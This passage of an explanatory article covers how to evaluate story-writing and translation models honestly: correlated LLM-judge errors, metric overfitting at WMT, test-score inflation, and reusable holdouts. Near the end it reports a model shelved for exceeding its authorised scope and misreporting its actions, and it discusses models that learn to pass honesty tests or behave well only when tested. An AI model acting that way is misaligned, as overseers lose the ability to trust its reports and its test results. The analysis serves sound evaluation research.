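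In Gehrmann's test on summaries, the two reasoning models agreed with each other 89% of the time, while human raters agreed 73% of the time. But the prompted models matched the human labels only 70% to 74% of the time. If two judges were each right 72% of the time on a yes-or-no question and made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 60% of the summaries and both be wrong on about 8%. To agree on 89%, they would both have to be wrong on about 22%.

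Some of those shared mistakes may be errors in the human labels. Label errors can't explain all of them, though, because a metric fine-tuned on human ratings of similar summaries correlated with the labels at 0.59, compared with 0.50 for the best prompted model. The labels therefore contained information that both reasoning models missed.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to express this loss. If $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$ between their errors, they provide about as much information as

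$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. With the figures above, the correlation between the two judges of summaries would be about 0.73, which makes them worth 1.2 independent judges.

Kohli had nine judges from seven model families classify whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, so the majority label was unusually reliable. The judges' average error correlation, $\bar\rho$, was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above $1/\bar\rho$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but less than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

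The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member was right 71.8% of the time. On two similar datasets the best member was more accurate than the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. A team without human labels can't tell which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible precaution. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shopping, describes a panel of 21 judge configurations that did better than any single one, although together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes.

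Choosing judges from different companies does not reliably make their errors more independent. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found almost no such difference among the six leading models it tested, whose errors correlated at 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The judges compared pairs of answers from RewardBench, where the better answer is already known. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better answer 92% of the time on average, but their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

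Errors correlated at only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to the six leading ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But a more independent panel is not necessarily more accurate. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok together. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, by 71.3% to 68.0%.

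Correlated votes also make results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues had ten small judge configurations vote on sets of 100 pairs, which gave 1,000 votes per set. In one category of RewardBench, a statistical test that treated each vote as a separate observation found a significant difference in 79% of the sets, while a test that treated each pair as one observation found one in 52%. In mathematics, the two tests almost always agreed. A team that uses a panel should average the votes on each pair before testing for significance.

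Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Autonomous Research Agents* that a panel of judges restores independence only to the extent that its members differ. A judge tends to favour text that it finds predictable, and a model from the same family tends to write such text. A panel reduces this bias only if its other members find different text predictable. Debate between copies of one model has the same limit, because a false claim that sounds plausible to one copy will probably sound plausible to the rest. Calibration shows how uncertain a judge is but doesn't make it more independent. They conclude that the greatest independence comes from a signal that the model can't write for itself, such as an executable test or a held-out measurement. There is no executable test for a short story, so readers are the closest equivalent.

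Judges with a low average correlation can make different mistakes on ordinary stories and still share the weakness that a policy learned to exploit in training. GPT-4.1, for example, overrated answers from policies trained with other judges. When Hossain and colleagues gave a small group of judges a shared weakness, the measured correlation could fall while majority verdicts became less reliable.

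Reserving a judge for evaluation is worthwhile, but the choice of judge matters. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions and used GPT-OSS-120B only to evaluate them. One training judge was GPT-OSS-20B, from the same family as the evaluator, and the other was Qwen2.5-3B. The models trained with GPT-OSS-20B scored higher in 15 of the 16 like-for-like comparisons that the main results allow. The larger training judge may simply have been better, but it may also have trained the models to give answers that GPT-OSS models score highly. An evaluator from a third family would have helped to distinguish the two explanations.

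### What happened when translators optimised their metrics

Machine translation researchers have faced this problem for years, and they have regular, large-scale human evaluation, which most papers on writing lack.

Many translation systems generate several candidates and let a metric choose one. In *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, each candidate gets a score for its similarity to the others, and the system outputs the one with the highest average. If $C$ is the set of candidates and $M(y,y')$ is the metric's score for $y$ with $y'$ as the reference translation, the choice is

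$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(y, y')$$

This is like picking the best of 16 stories, except that the metric compares the candidates with one another. The usual baseline is greedy decoding, which always chooses the most likely next word.

*Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) reported a "metric gap" in some of these systems, in which learned metrics and older word-overlap metrics gave different estimates of the improvement. The paper suggested that the systems might be exploiting flaws in the learned metrics, and tested this with human ratings.

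*Adding Chocolate to Mint* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) measured how far the problem spreads from one metric to another. The table shows its scores for English-to-Chinese translation with 20 candidates per text. COMET and BLEURT are learned metrics, while BLEU and chrF count overlapping words or characters.

| How the system chose its translation | COMET | BLEURT | BLEU | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
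| Greedy decoding | 87.2 | 72.9 | 44.5 | 43.2 |
| Best candidate by COMET | 88.4 | 72.6 | 40.2 | 39.8 |
| Best candidate by BLEURT | 87.1 | 74.3 | 39.1 | 38.9 |

Choosing translations with each learned metric raised scores on that metric and lowered scores on every other metric in the table. The word-overlap metrics are crude and may have penalised good paraphrases, so their lower scores alone don't prove that the translations got worse.

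Comparing two kinds of improvement is more informative. When Pombal and colleagues replaced a 7-billion-parameter translator with a 70-billion-parameter one, COMET and chrF scores moved in the same direction for more than 70% of the texts. When they kept the small translator and used COMET to choose its translations, that share fell to about 63%. Even where chrF scores did not change, COMET scores rose by almost 2 points. Using BLEURT to choose the translations distorted COMET scores similarly, but less.

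The same pattern appeared with two LLM judges in Chinese-to-English translation. When Prometheus 2 chose the translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06. The other judge's score, from InstructScore, also improved slightly, but COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8. When InstructScore chose, the Prometheus 2 score again improved and COMET again fell. A researcher who trained on one of these judges and tested on the other would have seen both scores improve.

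Filtering training data with a metric did less damage to evaluation. Pombal and colleagues trained small models on 80,000 examples from a pool of 10 million, selected either at random or by one of three metrics. Each metric gave its highest score to a model trained on data it had selected. But most of the other metrics also scored the filtered models above the one trained on random data, and filtering by CometKiwi improved every score, including BLEU, which rose from 21.7 to 26.2. The metrics were therefore good evidence that filtering helped, though they were not reliable for choosing the best filter.

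#### What people thought of the translations

In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) added the human ratings. They generated 128 translations of each text with Gemini 1.0 Pro and used different metrics to choose among them. They then collected professional-style error annotations for 400 texts in each of six language pairs.

Translations chosen with the metric MetricX-QE scored higher than greedy ones on six other learned metrics. On XCOMET-XXL, the average rose from 82.3 to 84.4. People did not rate the chosen translations as better overall, and rated those from English to Malayalam as significantly worse. Choosing with other single metrics didn't generally help either. In one Chinese text, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Two metrics favoured a fluent mistranslation in which the seller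 doesn't have the item in stock.

Combining metrics worked better. When Kovacs and colleagues ranked the candidates by several metrics and chose the one with the best average rank, people significantly preferred the result to greedy decoding. So combining diverse metrics can improve a system even when none of them is safe for evaluating it afterwards.

Earlier studies had found that people preferred translations chosen by a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that ordinary translations have improved so much that choosing by metric now brings little real benefit, so the metric's bias makes up more of the result. If they are right, a judge adequate for testing weak story writers could mislead as the writers improve. But only one person rated each translation, so the study can't show how much raters would have disagreed.

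#### The contests of 2024 and 2025

The annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a contest that ranks systems first by metrics and then by human evaluation. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2024) describes an evaluation that used professional annotators and covered 11 language pairs. One entrant, Tower-v2, had used COMET, an automatic metric, to choose its translations. Pombal and colleagues report that it came first in all 11 pairs by automatic metrics, but not by human evaluation.

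Swapping COMET for another metric would not have fixed the ranking. COMET scored 0.828 on comparisons involving Tower-v2, where 1 means perfect agreement with people about which system is better and how confidently. Three other learned metrics scored between 0.820 and 0.822. Pombal and colleagues trained a correction that predicts the score COMET would have given if it hadn't influenced the system. The correction also scored 0.828 overall and did slightly better than COMET among the strongest systems (0.685 to 0.678), so it could not replace the annotators either.

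In 2025, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT used metrics as rewards in reinforcement learning. One reward came from XCOMET-XXL and another from DeepSeek-V3 using GEMBA, a method of prompting a language model to grade translations. The organisers' automatic ranking combined five scorers, but three of them resembled these rewards. One was a smaller version of XCOMET, and two were other language models using a GEMBA prompt.

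The automatic ranking placed Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every language pair but one. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, published that ranking with a warning that it might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output. The human results, which also ranked a human translation as if it were an entrant, were less flattering:

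| Translation from English into | Automatic rank | Rank according to people | Human score | Best machine's human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1 | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
| Czech | 1 | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| Estonian | 1 | 5–6 | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Japanese | 1 | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 1 | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

A range means that the annotators' scores couldn't separate the systems within it. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best overall and reached the top group in 14 of 16 language pairs.

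Kocmi and colleagues suggest that training on metrics may explain the difference, but a contest isn't a controlled experiment. The Arabic result probably has a separate cause. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, and automatic metrics are likely to fail to penalise that mistake whether or not anyone has trained on them. Optimising metrics had made them unreliable measures of Shy-hunyuan-MT's quality, but it was still a strong system, with the best results in human evaluation in 10 language pairs among open models of up to 20 billion parameters.

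Human evaluation also had problems. The correlation between annotators on a shared set of texts ranged from 0.17 to 0.96 across language pairs. Professional human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs, which may partly reflect the annotators' tastes. The annotators were still a better check on Shy-hunyuan-MT than five metrics, because no system had trained on their judgments.

### Audit tests in schools

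School testing has the same problem, with pupils in place of models and teachers in place of developers. In the 1990s Texas used a statewide test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, to reward or penalise pupils, teachers and schools, and scores rose quickly. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) examined whether pupils had learned as much as those scores implied.

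Klein and colleagues used a second test, the National Assessment of Educational Progress, to audit the state test. It covers similar subjects and allows comparison with the rest of the country. They found that Texan fourth-graders had improved significantly more in mathematics on the national test than fourth-graders elsewhere, but that their gains on the state test were larger still. According to Education Next's *RAND versus RAND*, Texas's gains on the national test were generally small and similar to those of other states, while its scores on the state test were "soaring".

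Another team at RAND, the research organisation where Klein worked, had recently praised Texas for its progress on the national test. The two teams' conclusions are easier to reconcile if one separates whether Texan pupils had improved from whether the state test showed by how much. A school system or a team training a writing model can make real progress while scores on its own test overstate it.

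The same method works for a judge's score. Since a judge and a group of readers may use different scales, each gain first has to be divided by the spread of scores before training:

$$g = \frac{\bar{s}_{\text{after}} - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{SD}_{\text{before}}}, \qquad R = \frac{g_{\text{audit}}}{g_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose the judge's average score for a model's isekai stories rises from 6 to 7, and its scores for the old stories had a standard deviation of 1. The judge's gain is 1 standard deviation. If the readers' average rises from 5.8 to 6.1, with a standard deviation of 1.5, their gain is 0.2 standard deviations. $R$ is then 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, so a fifth of the judge's gain carried over to readers.

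A low ratio can also have causes other than inflation. Readers' ratings contain a lot of random error, which increases their spread and shrinks the standardised gain. The audit may also cover things that training never tried to improve, just as a national test may include topics that Texan schools taught later. A control helps to separate these causes from inflation. Klein and colleagues used pupils in other states, and a model developer can use a larger model that nobody tuned towards the judge, like the 70-billion-parameter translator in Pombal and colleagues' comparison. If $R$ is 0.7 for the larger model and 0.2 for the newly trained one, random error in readers' ratings can't explain the difference.

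### A design for about $2,000

Suppose a small team has fine-tuned an open chatbot on human-written stories and frozen the result. It wants to claim that readers prefer the new model's stories to the original chatbot's. The prices and assumptions about readers below are illustrative, and a real team should replace them with figures from a small pilot.

Someone outside the team writes 200 new story prompts. Each model writes one story of about 500 words per prompt, with the same settings, and the team keeps every story. Asking both models for the same length prevents the easiest way of inflating scores, which is to write longer stories.

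| Part | Size | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | 30 people, 20 pairs each, at 6 minutes a pair and $20 an hour | $1,200 |
| Editors | 2 people, the same 40 pairs, at 10 minutes a pair and $50 an hour | $670 |
| LLM judges | 2 judges, 200 pairs, both orders, with and without a rubric | $50 |
| Programmed checks | Length, formatting and repeated phrases in all 400 stories | $0 |

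Three people read each pair of stories, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one. They also give a one-sentence reason, which makes it harder to answer without reading. Six minutes is reasonable for two stories totalling 1,000 words. WMT's annotators took 5 to 25 minutes per 1,000 source words, but they had to mark every error.

The readers provide 600 votes, but the three votes on each pair are not fully independent. If their correlation is 0.2, by Kohli's formula they count as $3/1.4$, or about 2.1, independent votes, for a total of about 430. The margin of error would then be about 5 percentage points. Readers' tastes also differ, and if the rate at which they choose the new model typically varies by 10 points from person to person, the margin grows to about 6 points. Five readers doing 120 pairs each would cost the same but give a margin of about 10 points, so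 it is better to recruit many readers and give each a short task.

With 30 readers, the team has an 80% chance of detecting an improvement if readers in general would choose the new model about 59% of the time. If they would choose it only 55% of the time, the team would miss the improvement more than half the time. A team that expects such a small improvement needs a larger study or a more modest claim.

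Editors read 40 pairs and name the worst fault in each story, so the team can report faults that ordinary readers may have missed. If a fault occurs in one in ten of the new model's stories, there is less than a 2% chance that none of its 40 stories contains it. Forty pairs are too few to estimate what editors prefer, since the margin of error would be about 15 points.

Following Hossain and colleagues' results, the team uses two judges, a leading commercial model and a small open-weight model. Neither comes from a family that wrote, filtered or graded any of the training data, including, as far as anyone knows, the data behind the original chatbot. Each judge compares every pair twice without a rubric, with the order reversed the second time. It then does the same with a rubric written by someone who hasn't seen the team's criteria. The team averages the verdicts on each pair, so the sample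 size stays at 200 however many verdicts it collects.

The team includes the judges to compare their choices with the readers'. If both choose the new model about equally often, the team has some reason to use these judges for similar models later. If the judges choose it much more often, their stated reasons and the programmed checks may help the team see what they are overrating.

Before anyone reads a story, the team writes down which results would count against its claim that readers prefer the new model. It will make that claim only if the whole 95% interval for the readers' choices is above 50%. Suppose the judges choose the new model 68% of the time and readers choose it 52% of the time, with an interval from 46% to 58%. The team then has to report that it found no clear preference among readers and that the judges overstated the improvement. If readers choose the new model only 42%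 of the time, with an interval from 36% to 48%, the team has to state in the abstract that readers prefer the original chatbot, even if both judges favor the new model.

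## Keep the evaluation independent through repeated use

A test that is never used in training can still become a target, because people use its results to decide what to do next. Suppose the team with the $2,000 study finds that readers prefer the original chatbot. It changes a setting, trains again, and has readers compare stories written from the same 200 prompts. After several rounds it publishes the version that did best, so readers' choices determined which model was published even though they were never used as a reward.

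### What picking the winner adds to a score

Researchers choose a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), a system prompt, hyperparameters such as the learning rate, and which finished runs to write up. If they consult the final test for each choice, the published score is partly due to luck.

Suppose a team scores 20 checkpoints on 1,000 prompts, and every checkpoint would beat the baseline exactly half the time if the supply of prompts were unlimited. The standard error of each win rate is

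$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{1000}} \approx 0.016$$

or 1.6 points. The largest of 20 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winning checkpoint should score about $50 + 1.87 \times 1.6$, or 53%. The extra 3 points are luck. With five checkpoints the expected excess is 1.8 points, and with 1,000 it is 5.1.

You can't detect this from an ordinary confidence interval, because there is a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 checkpoints has a 95% interval entirely above 50%.

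These figures are for independent errors, but checkpoints from one run tend to do well or badly on the same prompts. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the excess is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. At a correlation of 0.75, it would be 1.5 points instead of 3. Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so picking the top scorer usually finds a better model, but it is a mistake to report the score used to pick it.

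Reusing a test set does more damage when a team combines many changes that scored well on it than when the team picks the single best one. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 random variables and labelled each example by a coin flip, so no method could predict the labels with better than 50% accuracy. Their simulated analyst kept variables that appeared to predict the label in both the training data and a hidden set of 10,000 examples, then combined 500 of them. On the same hidden set, the combination appeared to be over 63% accurate. A team that tries 500 small changes to a prompt on one benchmark, then combines all those that seemed to help, is doing much the same thing.

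*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on machine learning competition leaderboards that uses no knowledge of the subject. The attacker submits random answers many times, keeps the submissions that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them. With 4,000 hidden labels, the best of 500 random submissions would score about 52%, but the vote would score about 58%. On new data, the vote would still be right only half the time.

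Honest competitors seem to do far less harm. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a contest on the competition site Kaggle to predict the quality of photographs. The public leaderboard used 3,600 photographs, and the final ranking used a different 8,400. The leading teams' scores on the two sets differed by no more than chance would explain. Reusing a test is therefore a serious concern mainly when the test is small, the claimed gain is a few points, or the team tunes closely to the results.

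### Separate development from the final test

A team can remove most of this luck with ordinary discipline:

1. Before training, divide the prompts at random. Use one part for every choice of checkpoint, prompt and setting, and lock the other part away for the final test.
2. Fix the number of looks at the final test, preferably at one. A team that wants to test five models should name them all in advance and allow for the extra chances of a lucky result. A simple correction widens each margin of error from 1.96 to 2.58 standard errors, or from 3.1 to 4.1 points with 1,000 prompts.
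3. Write the analysis plan before the first look. It should state how the team will choose the checkpoint, which version of the judge it will use and with what prompt, which comparison is the main one, and how it will score empty or unfinished stories.
4. Score the chosen model and the baseline, and report the result whatever it is.
5. If anyone then uses the result to change the model, move those prompts to the development set and write new ones for the next final test.

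The disadvantage is a smaller final test. If a team with 1,000 prompts reserves 200 for that test, the standard error of a win rate rises from 1.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The team can recover some precision by writing more prompts, which is cheaper than recruiting more readers.

Using new prompts removes the effect of luck in choosing prompts, but not the judge's bias. The final test therefore still needs human readers, or at least a judge that wasn't used in development. The more elaborate methods that follow have the same limit, because they only keep a score close to what the same judge would give over all possible prompts.

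### Reuse a hidden set without giving much away

Writing new prompts for every final test becomes tedious, so statisticians have looked for safe ways to reuse old ones. Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout, an algorithm called Thresholdout, stands between the team and the hidden prompts. For a writing model it would work like this:

1. The team asks for the win rate of a new version. The program computes it on the development prompts and on the hidden prompts.
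2. If the two rates are within a threshold of each other, such as 1 point plus some random noise, the program returns the development rate. The team learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they are further apart, the team has fitted its model too closely to the development prompts. The program returns the hidden rate with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops answering.

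Dwork and colleagues proved that, with high probability, every answer given before the budget runs out is close to the true rate. The number of questions the team can ask grows exponentially with the number of hidden examples, but the number of times it can overfit grows only about as fast as the square of the number of hidden examples. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also points out this limit and proposes an alternative method.

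The proof requires far more data than a writing benchmark contains. Answering 20 questions to within 5 points, with a 5% chance of any failure and the smallest possible budget, would take about 4.5 million hidden prompts under the theorem's settings. A standard bound gives equally strong protection with 20 fresh sets of 1,340 prompts, or about 27,000 in all. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings in their experiment than the proof allows, and the method still worked. It reported accuracies close to 50% when the labels were coin flips, and when they added 20 variables that did carry information, the analyst still built a good classifier. The reusable holdout is promising for a large test that many people query, but new prompts are better for a paper with two or three final tests.

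Blum and Hardt's method, the Ladder, protects only the best score so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. When a team submits a model, the Ladder compares its score with the team's previous best. If the new score is better by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes it, rounded. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the team can't learn from small fluctuations.

Let $k$ be the number of submissions and $n$ the number of hidden examples. Up to constant factors, the error on an ordinary leaderboard can reach the first of these quantities, while the Ladder's stays below the second:

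$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \qquad\qquad \left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

Increasing the number of submissions from 20 to 2,000 multiplies the first by ten but raises the second by only about 36%. No method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$.

A fixed margin is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also provide a version that sets the margin automatically. A new model has to beat the old one by at least one standard error of the difference between them, computed on the same examples. They call this test a heuristic because a team's models are no longer independent once it has seen some results. The test still resisted the majority-vote attack well. When they applied it to the Kaggle submissions, a few of the top ten places changed, but none of the changes was statistically significant.

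A team can also easily apply the Ladder informally by agreeing to ask only whether a new version clearly beats the current best and to ignore smaller differences. Blum and Hardt suggest that competitors who already behave this way may be one reason leaderboards hold up better than the theory would predict. The protection weakens when one competitor has several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of examples needed to keep the error within $\epsilon$ grows in proportion to $M/\epsilon^3$, ignoring logarithms, where $M$ is the number of accounts. Five groups in one company that share their results but keep separate records of their best scores would create the same problem.

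### Let someone else hold the test

A developer can't tune a model to prompts it has never seen, but it can still train for the kinds of task that it knows a benchmark contains. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, analyse this as a game between an evaluator and a developer. A task $f$ may be one prompt or a whole benchmark, $f(\theta)$ is the score of model $\theta$ on it, and $\mu(f)$ is its importance to society. The evaluator wants the developer to maximise

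$$u_E(\theta) = \sum_f \mu(f)\, f(\theta)$$

but knows only some of the tasks. The developer may know of others. The evaluator announces how it will choose tasks and compute the score, the developer chooses a model, and then the evaluator runs the test.

If the evaluator publishes a fixed list that omits some tasks, no scoring rule can guarantee the best model for society. Developers have no reason to train for the omitted tasks, and a different model could always be best at an important one. For example, a published story test with only romance, mystery and fantasy prompts gives developers no reason to improve their horror stories.

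Now suppose the evaluator keeps its list of tasks secret and draws one at random. The developer does best by training for every task it thinks might come up, weighted by how likely each seems. If it suspects horror is on the list, it will train for horror even if the evaluator never thought of it. So the evaluator benefits when the developer overestimates what the evaluator knows.

Truong and colleagues prove that society's loss is then at most

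$$4B \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\mu, \tilde\pi)$$

where $B$ is the largest possible gap between two models' scores on any task, and TV is the total variation distance between the tasks' true importance $\mu$ and the developer's beliefs $\tilde\pi$ about the test. If four genres matter equally and the developer expects them with probabilities of 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the distance is 0.1 and the loss is at most $0.4B$. Since the loss can never exceed $B$ anyway, the bound is informative only when the distance is below a quarter. Developers with badly mistaken beliefs may still train for the wrong things.

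A single task also gives a very noisy score. Using $k$ tasks cuts the variance to roughly $1/k$ of its former value, but if the evaluator reveals them afterwards, the developer learns more about what to expect next time. After $t$ rounds with $N$ possible tasks, the bound on the loss grows to

$$4B\,\frac{kt}{kt+N}$$

To keep the test useful, the evaluator has to keep finding and filling gaps in it, for instance by following up users' complaints about failures the test missed. Drawing new prompts from the same genres every month would prevent memorisation but not this kind of specialisation.

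Truong and colleagues simulated the game with tasks based on 48 models' answers to the MMLU-Pro knowledge test. The evaluator knew 90 of 400 tasks, and these covered only four of eight underlying skills. A developer that knew of all eight skills and had enough data came close to the social optimum under the random test, but not under the published one. The loss kept growing over 200 rounds if the evaluator never corrected its list, and it grew faster when each round revealed more tasks. If the evaluator did correct the list, the loss rose and then fell.

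The simulated developer only chose a mix of skills and did not train a language model. Real developers' beliefs are hard to measure, and evaluators may be slow to add tasks. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a well-known public benchmark, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. They also acknowledge that outsiders can't easily audit a private test.

When testing open-ended qualities, the evaluator should keep the prompts secret and also withhold or vary the judge and the rubric. If developers know that GPT-4o judges a private story test, then even without seeing a single prompt, they can train their models to write stories that GPT-4o scores highly.

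An outside tester can do this and can also count how many versions a developer submits. Both sides should agree beforehand that the tester may publish a bad result. The tester should return only as much detail as the purpose requires, because the developer could use a full set of graded stories in its next round of training. The tester can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompts at the start and release the prompts when it retires them, so that anyone can check that the prompts didn't change in between.

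### When a test decides whether to release a model

In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the company's own tests. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that these concerned whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its actions.

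The failure is good evidence that these tests could still detect problems. OpenAI had a commercial reason to want a pass, and if training had thoroughly optimised the model for these tests, it would probably have passed. A pass after further training would be harder to interpret, because its meaning would depend on how the developer had used the failure.

Suppose 100 models fail the earlier honesty test, which passes 90% of honest models and 10% of dishonest ones. Their developers retrain them, and 30 become honest. On a new test of the same accuracy, 27 honest and 7 dishonest models pass, so 79% of those that pass are honest. If the developers instead trained on transcripts from the failed test and then reused it, half of the 70 models that are still dishonest might have learned to pass it. Then 27 honest and 35 dishonest models pass, and only 44% of those are honest.

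Training on the transcripts can still be worthwhile if it makes more of the models honest, so it is best to use the failed test for training and a different one for the release decision. The new test has to differ enough that tricks learned from the old one don't work on it. Each failure may use up a test, so a developer should have several release tests in reserve.

Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate algorithm can help keep an evaluation independent by revealing little about the results. It answers only yes or no, and it stops after a fixed number of questions or a fixed number of yes answers. Suppose each question is whether a model passes, and a bad model has a 0.1% chance of passing because of a lucky draw of prompts. If the algorithm stops after one pass, the chance of a lucky pass on the 20th attempt is at most 21 times as high, or 2.1%. If it allows three passes, the multiplier is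 1,351, which puts the upper limit above 100% and so guarantees nothing.

This protection disappears if developers see scores or transcripts. OpenAI clearly learned more than just pass or fail, since Jain could say where the model had done worse. The bound also doesn't cover a model that has learned to behave well only in situations resembling the test.

### Judges age

A judge's accuracy depends on which models' answers it grades, so it can decline as new models appear. Singh, Xu and colleagues measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2026), using questions with known answers. They fine-tuned three language models as judges, using three training methods for each, and asked every judge to pick which of two answers from the same model was correct. One collection of answers came from older models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and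 another came from newer models, which solved 42% to 50%.

All nine judges trained on the older models' answers were less accurate on the newer models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The drop might be partly due to better models making subtler mistakes, but the results of retraining suggest that this isn't the only cause. Training the judges on newer answers instead improved their accuracy on those answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, and eight of the nine retrained judges were then more accurate on newer answers than on older ones. The retrained judges remained usable on older answers, with accuracy between 3.3 points below and 2.1 points above that of the original judges.

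In 17 of 18 comparisons, the judges also did worse on questions not in their training data, by as much as 10.2 points. Someone who validates a judge on questions from its training data may therefore overestimate how well it will do on a new benchmark.

Singh and colleagues studied small, fine-tuned judges on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, so their figures don't show how quickly a large commercial judge loses accuracy on short stories from newer models. Their results are still a reason to repeat the comparison with readers whenever the starting model changes. A team that updates or replaces its judge should also rescore the old model's saved stories, because otherwise a change in the judge could be mistaken for a change in the writing.

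Even a measure held out of training can lose accuracy when developers train a model against a different measure.

### What a paper should disclose

Readers can judge most of these problems for themselves if a paper states:

- how many checkpoints, prompts, settings and runs the team scored on the final test, including those it abandoned
- how and on what data it chose the published version
- when it wrote the analysis plan, and any later departures from it
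- the judge's exact version, prompt and settings, and any part that the judge or a related model played in producing the training data or rewards
- how well the judge agreed with people on this model's outputs, and when the team last checked
- who held the test, how often the developer submitted a model, and what results came back
- for a release test, every earlier failure, and whether the developer trained on anything it learned from them
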